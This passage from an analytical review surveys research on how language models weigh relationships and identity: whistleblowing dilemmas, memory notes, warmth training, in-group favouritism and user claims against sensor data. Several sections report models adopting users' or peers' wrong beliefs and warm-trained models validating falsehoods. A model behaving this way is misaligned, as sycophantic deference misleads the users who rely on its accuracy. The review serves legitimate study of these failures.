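Willingness to report fell at every step, though even for relatives the averages stayed near the middle of the scale. The writing task changed how much closeness mattered. In the second experiment, the gap between strangers and relatives was 1.0 points among people who had just written about why justice matters more than loyalty, and 1.8 among those who had argued the opposite. The third experiment found a smaller difference in the same direction, of borderline statistical significance.

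These ratings are people's guesses about how they would behave. Participants also rated all four relationships for each offence, which may have encouraged them to distinguish between the relationships. In a final experiment, Waytz and colleagues measured actual reporting by letting online workers recommend blocking someone who had handed in sloppy work, but that person was always a stranger.

People may protect a friend without thinking it is right. *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021) makes this distinction in its title, and the main study of language models uses it in its questions.

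### The same dilemma for models

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, all released in 2025 or earlier. The paper cites Waytz and colleagues, and 2023 research on bystanders by West, Huff and Saldana, for the finding that people report those close to them less often.

In each prompt, someone witnesses an offence committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The offence is assault, fraud or burglary, at one of four levels of severity. Fraud, for example, ranges from padding a travel claim by $20 to padding a department's travel budget by $20,000 with fabricated paperwork. The prompt then asks one of three questions: is it right to report it, do people report it, or do you report it? The model answers yes or no and gives a reason. Each of the 16 combinations of severity and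 closeness has 27 prompts per question, for a total of 1,296.

On all three questions, all six models favoured reporting more often as the offence got worse and less often as the relationship got closer. When asked whether reporting was right, each model had a median rate above 90% across the 16 combinations. When asked what they would do themselves, the models also chose reporting more than 90% of the time on average, but they predicted that people would report only about half the time. Closeness affected these predictions much more than the other answers.

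In one prompt, the witness's best friend pries open the doors of a home and takes the valuables. o3-mini answered that reporting this was right, because the crime could harm others and friendship shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act. When asked whether people do report it, o3-mini answered no, because loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend may keep them from doing so.

The researchers also counted the moral words in each explanation, using a dictionary that sorts them into categories such as fairness and loyalty. o3-mini's second explanation contains three moral words, "loyalty" and "betraying", which count toward loyalty, and "illegal", which counts toward authority. Two thirds of its moral words therefore concern loyalty. In the first explanation, 60% of the moral words concern fairness and none concern loyalty.

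Across the models, the share of loyalty words generally rose as the relationship to the culprit got closer. The dictionary may exaggerate this rise because it also counts "family" and "kin" as loyalty words, so a model can raise its score just by repeating who the culprit is. But such repetition doesn't easily explain why the rise was steepest when models predicted human behaviour, since the prompts name the relationship under all three questions. A text classifier that doesn't rely on counting words gave similar results.

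### How firm are the high reporting rates?

The researchers say that relationships have a negligible influence on what the models consider right. The influence may look small partly because the rates are so close to 100%. A drop from 99% to 95% is about twice as large in log-odds as a drop from 60% to 40% (1.65 compared with 0.81), though it looks much smaller in percentage points. A model could therefore be inclined to protect friends even if this rarely changes a yes to a no when the crime is clear. Testing more ambiguous cases, or using the probabilities behind the answers, would measure this inclination better.

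The high rates also don't hold for every model. A supplementary test covered four versions of OLMo that differed in size and post-training. One version judged reporting right in 84% of cases, but answered that it would report in only 53% and predicted that people would report in 11%. Another predicted that people would report in 75% of cases, though it judged reporting right in 58%.

It is also unclear how well the models predict human behaviour. Four annotators assessed 80 of the scenarios, and the models' answers closely matched theirs, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. However, according to the paper, the annotators decided whether each case *should* be reported, so their agreement with the models can't establish that people would report only half of these crimes.

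### Somebody else's friend

The burglar in the prompt is "their best friend", meaning the witness's, and the question is "Do you report it?" The friendship is between two third parties and involves neither the model nor the user, whereas Waytz and colleagues' participants imagined catching their own friends and relatives. The models' strict answers may therefore show only that an outsider has no reason to protect a stranger's friend.

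Only 82% of DeepSeek-V3.1's replies to the question about the model's own decision were usable, compared with more than 99% of its replies to the other two questions. The researchers attribute unusable replies mainly to technical failures, but those should affect all three questions about equally. DeepSeek may sometimes have objected that it can't witness a crime, in which case the usable replies are a selected sample.

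The study gives at most weak support to the claim about excuses for "friends" in the group-chat experiment. Reporting falls with closeness, as the claim predicts. But an excuse makes the act itself seem less wrong, and none of the three questions is about how wrong the act was. A model could rate a burglary as equally wrong whoever committed it and still advise against reporting a brother.

A model may also act differently from how it says it would. A more direct test would give an agent a company's expense records and a way to contact the auditor, then vary only whether the employee who padded a claim is the agent's friend or a stranger. Researchers could then compare whether the agent reports the fraud and whether its reports play it down.

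So far, there is better evidence that models are lenient toward users (see the previous section) than that they are lenient toward friends, but the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

### Breaking a rule for someone close

A relationship can also give someone a reason to do wrong. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help somebody. In one, a gang holds a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The relational version replaces the hostages with "your family" and keeps the same two options. The model takes the role of the person who must choose, and the people close to that person benefit from the wrongdoing instead of committing it.

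The researchers sampled each model 60 times per dilemma, using three question formats and both orders of the options, and calculated

relational shift = P(break the rule for someone close) − P(break the rule for a stranger)

In two other versions, they added vivid details of suffering or spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. The table shows the average shift toward breaking the rule, in percentage points.

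| Who answered | Close relationship | Vivid suffering | Benefits spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.2 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek models | 7.2 | 6.9 | 9.5 |
| OpenAI models | 6.7 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| Anthropic models | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Meta models | 4.9 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-based models | 4.5 | 6.9 | 13.0 |
| Qwen models | 3.1 | 5.8 | 12.9 |

Relationships moved people the most, while spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on every developer's models. But the gap between people and models is less certain than the averages suggest. The 95% confidence interval for people's relational shift runs from 5 to 19 points, which includes the averages for DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models' averages also come from 108 dilemmas, while people's come from 20. Participants were told to go with their gut feeling, which could have increased the influence of family on their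 answers.

Averages can also hide large differences between one developer's models. The two largest DeepSeek models had a mean relational shift of 10.7 points, close to the human figure, so the third and smallest must have been near zero. Newer commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were generally less sensitive to context than older ones. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from late 2025.

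Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether family ties mattered in the same dilemmas for models as for people. The rank correlation was positive for 18 of the 22 models, but it never exceeded 0.47 and was only 0.03 for GPT-5.1. The researchers describe many models' responses to relationships as weaker than people's responses or inconsistent with them.

Some of that inconsistency may come from the survey. Each participant saw only one of the four versions of a dilemma, so each version received about 33 answers. With so few answers, the standard error of the human shift for a single dilemma is about 12 points, as large as the average shift. Even a model that responded exactly as the wider population does would correlate imperfectly with such noisy figures.

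Relationships affected some models' answers in a more human-like way when closeness came with a clear duty of care, such as in a decision about a sibling's rehabilitation instead of a stranger's.

### Impartial, or blind to loyalty?

A model that mostly ignores who the culprit is could be admirably fair. A burgled household loses as much whether or not the burglar has a loyal friend. Every burglar is also probably somebody's friend or relative, so a model that advised witnesses to protect their friends and relatives would protect nearly every burglar. Waytz and colleagues found that participants who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing, although the correlation was modest (0.28).

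The opposite view is that family and friends have special claims on us, and that a model should give those claims some weight. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, found that people considered it more moral to help a stranger than a relative when the helper did not have to choose between them. When the helper did have to choose, people thought worse of someone who helped the stranger than of someone who helped the relative. *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017) reports three studies in which participants rated impartial people as less moral than partial ones. These findings support a duty to help family, but they do not show that the duty covers hiding a relative's burglary.

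The impartial view seems right for serious crimes, since few people would accept friendship as a reason to stay silent about a beating that put someone in hospital. The view is much less convincing when a parent learns that their son padded a travel claim by $20. A sensible parent might tell him to pay the money back, but the whistleblower prompts allow only a yes or no answer on whether to report. A model that weighed loyalty appropriately would let closeness matter for the travel claim and hardly at all for the beating. Overall reporting rates can't distinguish such a model from one that is slightly biased toward friends in every case.

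The appropriate weight for loyalty also varies between cultures. The whistleblower study suggests that giving it little weight may be coherent but "culturally selective". Waytz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Americans considered whistleblowing more ethical than people in Japan, China and Taiwan did. Both studies of models used English prompts, and 86% of Sauter and Schirmer's participants had a European cultural background.

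Loyalty can also be a reason to report wrongdoing. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often face conflicting loyalties. An employee might report a friend out of loyalty to colleagues whom the fraud would harm. A model's decision to report therefore doesn't prove that it ignored loyalty.

This dispute makes leniency harder to assess than bias in belief. Friendship alone doesn't make Ana's account more accurate, but it may give her friend a legitimate reason to act differently toward her. A swap test can show that a model recommends reporting strangers more often than relatives, but whether that partiality is a fault depends on what relatives owe each other. Misdescribing the act is easier to condemn, because a model can advise the parent to speak to the son first and still say plainly that he committed fraud.

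Developers could also adjust how much weight a model gives to relationships. Sauter and Schirmer found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that separates the relational dilemmas from the originals, then added or subtracted it while the model answered. Over the range they tested, the fitted relational shift ran from about −3 to 14 points, and scores on tests of general ability fell by 1 to 3 points. They suggest that a model used for legal work might need less sensitivity to context and a personal assistant more. They tested only dilemmas where the close person benefits, so the method might not change how a model treats a friend who commits the crime.

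## Does a longer or warmer relationship with the model change what it accepts?

Models adopt a user's mistaken beliefs more often when a memory system has stored those beliefs, and training a model to sound warm makes it less accurate. A model also accepts wrong answers more readily from a peer when the prompt assigns both of them the same identity. Only the identity experiments include speakers who contradict each other, and none of these studies tests whether a model believes someone more because it has talked with them longer.

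### What a memory system keeps

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless a program puts the earlier text back into its context. Memory systems do this by extracting short notes from each conversation, retrieving them when the same user returns, and adding them to the prompt. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether notes from three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) make models repeat a user's mistakes.

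The benchmark, MIST, starts from 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas where people broadly agree on the right action. A language model generates a misconception for each science question that would lead someone to a particular wrong option, and a personal rule for each dilemma that would justify the immoral action. Two copies of a model then act out a conversation of up to four messages each. One plays a user who sticks to the mistaken view, and the other plays an assistant who kindly corrects the user. In one conversation, the user insists that the angle between emitted particles depends only on the directions people observe, while the assistant keeps explaining the role of conservation laws.

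The researchers then ask the model under test the original question alone, after the full transcript, or with the notes that one of the memory systems extracted. The table shows how often models switched to the user's wrong option on dilemmas they had answered correctly without any history.

| Model | Full transcript | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
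| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

On the science questions, the rates were between 1.5% and 5.7% with the transcript and between 2.8% and 14.4% with notes. The notes still raised the rate in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and memory system, but usually by only a few percentage points. One possible reason for the difference from the moral questions is that a stored moral rule, unlike a stored mistake about physics, looks like information about the user's values, which a personal assistant might defer to.

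The full transcript did much less harm than the notes, even though it contains more of the user's insistence, so having more history is not the main problem. The transcript also includes the assistant's corrections, which give the model a reason to doubt the user on this subject. Mem0 kept an average of only 1.3 notes per moral conversation, drawn mainly from what the user said.

Tests that varied the assistant's behaviour in the simulated conversations support this explanation. With Mem0, the rate on moral dilemmas was 43.7% when the assistant had agreed with the user and 42.1% when it had firmly disagreed, so the notes preserved almost nothing of the disagreement. With Zep, which stores more of the assistant's side, firm disagreement lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user eventually admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%.

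Bensal and colleagues mainly blame note extraction, but how the prompt presents the history also matters. The rate on moral dilemmas was 21.4% when they put the whole conversation into the prompt they normally used for memories, and 12.6% when they put it into a minimal prompt. Models may treat text labelled as a memory as something they should act on.

Notes can also help when the user is right. The researchers tested this by simulating users with correct views on dilemmas that the model had got wrong on its own. Mem0's notes led it to the right answer in 86.7% of these cases, compared with 72.3% for the full transcript. But with an equally agreeable assistant and a mistaken user, the notes led to the wrong answer in 43.7% of cases, compared with 15.5% for the transcript. The 14-point gain is also much less certain than the 28-point loss, because models rarely get these dilemmas wrong. GPT-5.2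 answers about 95% of them correctly without any history, so notes could make far more of its answers wrong than right.

### Fixing the notes

The researchers tried three remedies on Mem0. A warning that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions reduced the rate on moral dilemmas from 41.0% to 26.5%. Including the assistant's messages in the extraction reduced it to 20.3%. However, the researchers had labelled those messages as the user's so that Mem0 would process them, and as a result the notes often recorded the mistake and its correction as one confused opinion held by the user.

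The best remedy replaced the notes with a short summary of who had said what, which reduced the rate to 12.8%. The summaries were about as compressed as the memory systems' notes, so the improvement didn't come from giving the model more text. Accuracy on a separate test of recall from long conversations rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. The rate is still about twice as high as with the full transcript. Bensal and colleagues expect the summaries to work less well as conversations accumulate, because the method has no way to reconcile new information with old.

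These experiments vary what a model can recall about one user, and no other speaker disputes the user's claim. The earlier conversation is also short and about the same question the model later has to answer. A model that gives the user's answer may be responding to a reminder of the claim rather than to familiarity with the user. Testing which explanation is right would require a long, friendly history that never touches on the disputed subject.

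### Training a model to sound warm

A model can also sound friendly without remembering anything. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether a friendlier manner affects what models say. The researchers collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in warmer language while preserving its content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two Llama models of different sizes, a Mistral model and a Qwen model.

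In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) checked that the training had worked by scoring the models' language for warmth. The score compares how likely a text is after "The friend said" with how likely it is after "The stranger said". Human raters also judged the trained models to be warmer.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests, which covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.43 in an analysis that adjusted for model and task. The abstract gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points. The Oxford Internet Institute's (2026) summary of the study gives the example of asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, while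 a warmer one might call coughing an interesting response and seem to endorse it.

Further training can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so the researchers ran several controls:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
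- Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer.
- Instructions to be warm, without any training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

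The cold-style control is the most convincing because it used the same conversations and a very similar training procedure. But it doesn't show which part of the warm style causes the errors. The warm replies were more validating as well as friendlier, and the validation could be what makes a model less likely to contradict someone.

### Are warm models more deferential, or just less accurate?

The warm models made 7.43 percentage points more errors than the originals when the user stated no belief, and 11 points more when the user stated a wrong one. By a rough subtraction, only about a third of the 11 points comes from extra deference to the user. The rest is a general loss of accuracy, which would also affect users who stated no opinion.

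Ibrahim and colleagues also added first-person statements about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or the importance of the answer. Sadness had the largest effect, widening the gap in errors between warm and original models from 7.43 to 11.9 points. This is broadly consistent with the finding that a user's loneliness makes models less critical in moral disputes. When users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points.

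Some of the added statements expressed closeness to the model, which is the nearest this study comes to varying a relationship. These statements did not significantly change the gap between the warm and original models, which is some evidence against the idea that warm models become especially unreliable with people who treat them as friends. However, the comparison would miss any effect of closeness that was equally large in both kinds of model, and testing a single affectionate sentence gives only weak evidence about the effect of months of conversation.

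These tests don't include a second speaker either. Warmth training changes a model's manner toward every user, so it gives the model no obvious reason to prefer Ana to Ben. The training could still favour Ana indirectly if she sounded sad and Ben didn't. The five models are also old, all from 2024.

### When two peers disagree

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a persona, a short description of a person's age, job and interests. The model first answered a question on its own. It then received arguments for different answers from two other agents, one with a persona similar to its own and one with a very different persona. The researchers randomised the order of the two replies and analysed only questions that the model had initially answered correctly.

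In the main test, both peers are wrong, so accuracy gives the model no reason to prefer either. The researchers measure favouritism as

tribe coefficient = P(adopts the similar peer's wrong answer) − P(adopts the dissimilar peer's wrong answer)

The coefficient was positive for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B across seven question sets, and it grew with the difference in similarity between the two peers. When only one peer spoke, models accepted the same wrong content more often from the similar peer. Hiding the persona descriptions brought the coefficient close to zero, so the preference depends on the stated identities, not the arguments.

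The models' accuracy also improved more when the similar peer was right than when the dissimilar peer was, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from dissimilar peers. Telling the models to judge arguments only on their logic reduced the favouritism more than the other two remedies the researchers tried.

This is stronger evidence of identity-based trust than the memory and warmth studies provide, but it concerns similarity rather than friendship. The peers had no history with the model, and the design didn't present them as its friends. The model may also have been portraying its persona realistically, since a real person might prefer people like themselves. A persona can also convey competence, so a model playing a nurse that prefers another nurse's answer to a medical question may be judging expertise. One way to check would be to keep the same two peers and change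 the model's persona.

### Blue group, green group

Arbitrary group labels don't indicate which sources have more expertise. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks in which seven peers all gave the same wrong answer. In one version, the prompt assigned the model to Group Blue and labelled the peers as members of Group Blue or Group Green. Other versions distinguished AI systems from humans, or the model's own family from GPT models.

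Without any labels, models switched from their own answer to the peers' wrong one in 13.3% of trials. The table shows averages over the three kinds of label, including tests in which an eighth participant, the ally, gave the right answer.

| Group of the seven wrong peers | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
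| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

In log-odds, the difference between 16.7% and 7.6% is about 0.9. This figure is rough because it uses averages over many models, but it suggests that sharing a group with all seven peers matters less than the word of one person who is right 80% of the time (1.386). People seem to be much more sensitive to group membership. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which participants followed an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another, a difference of about 2.8 in log-odds.

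Speakers contradict each other only in the tests with an ally. When the seven wrong peers belonged to the model's group, adding an outsider who answered correctly made the model more likely to follow the peers. If the model had treated the outsider's answer as even slightly useful evidence, it should have followed them less often. The outsider's presence may have drawn attention to the group boundary, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

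Models favoured their own group more when peers were labelled with meaningless colours than when they were labelled as AI or human. They followed the wrong answer in 16.4% of trials when it came from their own colour group and 4.2% when it came from the other. The rates were 17.4% for AI peers and 11.8% for human peers, and the human rate was not significantly below the unlabelled baseline. Training that encourages models to respect what people tell them may offset some of their distrust of outsiders.

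Most of the favouritism disappeared when models reasoned step by step before answering. They followed wrong peers from their own group in 8.1% of trials and those from the other group in 5.6%, compared with 6.7% without labels. Neither rate differed significantly from that baseline, although a small effect of the colour labels remained.

False labels can also divide a group of agents. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents that saw labels for each other's model family tended to agree with those that shared their label, even when the researchers had shuffled the labels. This happened in all 24 experiments with visible labels and in none of the 12 without them. Similar reasoning among agents built on the same model can't explain agreement along false labels.

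### Favouritism that action counts miss

*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) studied how small preferences accumulate over repeated encounters. Each simulation had 20 agents split between two invented groups, Kappa and Tilon. Over 500 turns, agents met randomly chosen partners and could compliment, cooperate with, gossip to or criticise them, offer an alliance, or stay neutral. The study ran 20 simulations for each of six small open-weight models in each condition.

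"Trust" in this study is a score from 0 to 1 that the simulation updates by fixed rules. For example, a compliment adds 0.15 and criticism subtracts the same amount. When agents could see the group labels, they ended up with more trust in their own group than in the other. The average gap ranged from 0.014 to 0.100 depending on the model, so even the largest was smaller than the effect of one compliment. When the labels were hidden, there was no detectable gap.

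An auditor who only counted actions could easily miss this bias. Showing the labels to the Llama agents changed the frequency of each action by at most 0.6 percentage points. But the agents complimented partners from their own group at a rate 11.9 points higher than outsiders, whom they more often treated neutrally. No model criticised or gossiped more when the labels were visible. An audit of the group-chat agent could also miss bias if it counted how often the agent defended someone without recording whom it defended.

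Lee's study doesn't test whether agents believe each other. The agents make no factual claims, and an agent can compliment another without believing what the other says.

### Does favouritism survive when it has a price?

The agents in Lee's main experiment could give compliments without losing anything. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, argues that much apparent favouritism depends on this kind of choice. Chen placed eight agents in two arbitrary groups and had each divide ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. In one version, the agent could not keep any points. In the other, it could, so being generous left it with fewer points.

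When the agents had no history together, adding a price greatly reduced the label's effect. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a sizeable label effect in the version without a price, the median number of extra points for the agent's own group fell from about 6 to about 2. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the number fell from 9.57 to 2.25. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the points almost equally in both versions.

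Part of this fall occurs because an agent that keeps points has fewer to give away. In one set of trials, agents kept about four points and favoured their own group by about 2.6 points. That is more than 40% of the six points they gave away, compared with roughly 60% in the version where agents lost nothing by giving. The preference therefore weakened, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

Lee's results partly fit Chen's argument. In another condition, Lee limited each agent to two cooperative actions or alliance offers in every ten of its turns, and the average trust gap was smaller in all six models. But the simulation turned any attempt to exceed the limit into a neutral action, which could have narrowed the gap by itself.

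Chen's objection applies less clearly to *Truth or Tribe* and to Soffer and colleagues' experiments. A model that abandons a correct answer for a peer's wrong one fails at its task, so favouritism already lowers its accuracy. However, the effect of step-by-step reasoning suggests that labels matter most when a model answers with little reasoning.

### Loyalty or imitation?

Shared history had a larger effect than labels once favouritism had a downside. After ten rounds of interaction, agents in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured their own group by roughly 3.5 to 8 points more than with the label alone. To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with scripted ones. When everyone in the script shared equally, favouritism fell to between 0 and 1.6 points. When the agent's own group favoured the other side in the script, all 15 models did the same. The agents seem to have copied their group's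 behaviour rather than developed a loyalty of their own.

An individual's past behaviour could outweigh group membership. In another script, a member of the agent's group had been stingy to the agent and an outsider had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. Renaming the two candidates and hiding their group labels together removed nearly all of the favouritism. The agents had evidently been using the names to link each candidate to their past behaviour.

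Chen also provides some evidence on leniency. Nearly all the models gave nothing to a member of their own group who had been caught cheating, but several older or smaller models treated that member 1 to 4.3 points more leniently than an outsider who had done the same. The wrongdoer here belonged to the agent's own group, whereas the wrongdoer in the whistleblower prompts was someone else's friend.

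### A long-standing user against a newcomer

None of these studies has a long-standing user and a newcomer contradict each other in front of the same model. Chen's study comes closest. Its agents divided points between an established member of their group and someone who had just joined from another group, and the stronger models gave the established member about nine points and the newcomer about one. But giving someone more points doesn't necessarily mean believing them. An agent could reward the established member for past generosity and still believe the newcomer about a disputed fact. The two recipients also differed in past group membership, not only in how long the agents had known them.

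Even a clear difference in belief wouldn't prove bias, because a history can include evidence of reliability. Suppose a model gives new users an 80% chance of being right, equivalent to a record of four correct claims and one wrong one. Measured in log odds, a newcomer's claim then has a weight of ln 4, or 1.386. If Ana has made ten further claims that someone checked and found correct, her record becomes 14 right and 1 wrong, and her next claim has a weight of ln 14, or 2.639. Giving her nearly twice the newcomer's weight would be justified. If nobody had checked those ten claims, her weight should still be 1.386, however pleasant the conversations were.

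The results on memory can't answer this question either. They show that a model often adopts a stored belief when the person who held it is asking. Suppose Ben is now the user and contradicts something Ana said last month. Ana has the longer history with the model, but models give a user's claims more weight than those of a neutral third party. These two advantages would favor different people, and none of these experiments measures which is stronger.

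## What happens when a person's claim contradicts a sensor?

In the main experiment on this question, four language models nearly always followed the user's claim over raw motion-sensor data, but they probably couldn't read the data, so the result is weak evidence about whom they trust. They also tended to follow the user over smart-home logs that name the rooms, which is better evidence of a preference for people, but seldom over labelled health readings. Every claim came from the user, and the researchers didn't vary any relationship.

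### Weights that engineers choose

Conventional systems that combine several sensors use explicit weights. An engineer sets or estimates a reliability value for each source, and the program applies the log-odds rule or a similar one. Anyone who doubts the result can look up the weights and change them.

A person's statement can enter the same calculation. Naveen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Sensor*, built a mapping system for a robot that hears sentences such as "I left my backpack on the table" in a building with several tables. The system divides the building into small cubes and keeps a running score for each:

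score of a cube = sum of the camera evidence + sum of the evidence from what people have said

Both sums are logarithms of probabilities. A model trained for this task turns each sentence into a probability distribution over the map, which is wide when the sentence is vague.

The researchers also tried to get this spread from general-purpose language models, which were badly overconfident. Even when one model was told which object the speaker meant, its squared position errors averaged 24 times what its stated uncertainty implied on one set of scenes and 57 times on another. In 44 simulated searches, each system was scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave the true location, relative to a uniform guess. The camera alone scored −0.60. Adding the general-purpose models' estimates lowered the score to between −1.85 and −6.22, while adding the specially trained model's estimates raised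 it to 3.77.

Naveen and colleagues conclude that a robot would do better to ignore speech than to use overconfident estimates of what it means. This conclusion depends on the measure, because a logarithmic score penalizes a confident mistake far more than a vague answer. The best language-model version assigned substantial probability to the right place by the end of 36% of the searches, and the camera alone did so in none.

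The speech in this test is ambiguous but never false, so the test doesn't show how the system would handle someone who is wrong about the backpack. But an engineer can find a bad weight in such a system by comparing its stated uncertainty with its actual errors. A language model that reads sensor values and a person's claim as text has no separate weight to look up.

### The watch and its wearer

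Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, tested how language models resolve conflicts between users' claims and sensor data. In their example, a smartwatch's motion data indicate that its wearer is walking, but the wearer claims to be sitting at a desk. They call it authority inversion when a model follows the user's claim over sensor data that the system's designer meant to have priority.

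They created 252 conflicts with three kinds of sensor data:

- 144 activity-recognition conflicts, from two datasets, present 14 motion statistics in a form such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801".
- 48 smart-home conflicts present a log of events, such as a kitchen motion sensor switching on at 7:02.
- 60 health conflicts present labelled readings next to the person's usual values, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a baseline of 65.

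The researchers generated the readings from statistical distributions, known sensor layouts and clinical reference ranges instead of recording them from people. Each question had four possible answers, and in every case the user claimed a wrong one while the sensor data supported the correct one. The abstract mentions 576 conflicts across four datasets, but 576 is the 144 activity-recognition conflicts multiplied by the four models.

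The models were Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-35B, where the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The researchers took the first thing each model wrote, a letter from A to D, as its answer. The table shows how often the models chose the sensor's answer and the user's answer. In the remaining cases, they chose one of the other two options.

| Model | Motion data: sensor / user | Smart-home log: sensor / user | Health readings: sensor / user |
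|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% / 100% | 10% / 90% | 55% / 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% / 90% | 10% / 83% | 5% / 12% |
| GLM-4-9B | 0% / 100% | 8% / 92% | 25% / 0% |
| Qwen3-35B | 0% / 99% | 38% / 63% | 52% / 10% |

Zhang and colleagues report that models followed the user on motion data 88.8% to 100% of the time. The lowest rate in their detailed results is 90.0%, and the 88.8 figure seems to be the rate at which Llama followed the user minus the rate at which it followed the sensor. Either way, the models almost never chose the sensor's answer.

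The largest model did no better on motion data than the smallest. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, though, because the largest model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time.

### Readings that are easier to interpret

The models followed the user less as the sensor data became easier to understand. The sensor's share minus the user's averaged −0.97 for motion data, −0.65 for smart-home logs and +0.25 for health readings.

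The health result is less encouraging than the positive average suggests. Llama stopped following the user but did not start following the sensor. It chose neither the sensor's answer nor the user's in 83% of the health conflicts, and it picked the correct answer in 5%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. GLM chose neither answer in 75% of the conflicts.

The datasets also differ in subject matter, so Zhang and colleagues tried translating the same sensor data into words. This raised Llama's overall accuracy on the benchmark from 4.0% to 15.5%. Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy stayed at 15.1%, because small gains on the motion data offset losses on the other two kinds of data. Both models were still less accurate than guessing.

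Translating the sensor's numbers to make them readable didn't fully solve the problem, so either the translations were poor or the models preferred the user's claim even when they understood the data. Accuracy on the translated data without any user claim would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't give it.

### The paper's geometric account

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to how the models represent numbers. A model's final activations form an arrow in a space with between 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions. The model compares the arrow's direction with a stored direction for each answer letter and picks the closest match. Adding sensor data or a user's claim to the prompt turns the arrow, but only the part of the turn that lies along the answer directions can change the choice, so even a large turn may have no effect.

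The context integration ratio (CIR) measures how much of a source's effect is of the useful kind:

CIR = ‖Πδ‖ / ‖δ‖

Here δ is the turn the source causes, Πδ is the part of δ along the answer directions, and the bars denote length. Across the models, the ratio ranged from 0.027 to 0.080 for motion data and from 0.066 to 0.165 for the user's claims about the same activities.

In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a turn in a random direction would have a ratio of about √(4/4095), or 0.031. Only Llama's ratio for the motion data is close to this baseline, although the researchers describe the other models' ratios that way too. The two Qwen models have fewer dimensions, so their random baselines are about 0.040 and 0.044. In those models and GLM, the motion data's ratios were 1.4 to 2.4 times the baseline. The motion data therefore had some effect on the choice of answer, but the ratio doesn't show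 whether it moved the choice in the right direction.

The authority alignment index (AAI) takes direction into account. Let *F*ₛ be how far the sensor data push the model toward the correct answer and away from the user's, and let *F*ᵤ be how far the user's claim pushes it the other way. Then

AAI = (*F*ₛ − *F*ᵤ) / (|*F*ₛ| + |*F*ᵤ|)

The index runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value indicates authority inversion. On motion data it averaged −0.805.

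The researchers measure each push with a prompt that contains only one of the two sources, which limits what the index can show. If a model can't read the sensor data at all, *F*ₛ is zero, and any influence from the user produces an index of −1. Deference can't explain that zero, because there is no user's claim in the prompt to defer to. Now take a model that reads the sensor well but abandons it as soon as a person objects. With *F*ₛ = 3 and *F*ᵤ = 2, its index would be +0.2, even though it ends up following the user. The change would appear only in the last term of the paper's equation for the combined prompt:

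lead of the correct answer over the user's = initial lead + *F*ₛ − *F*ᵤ + interaction

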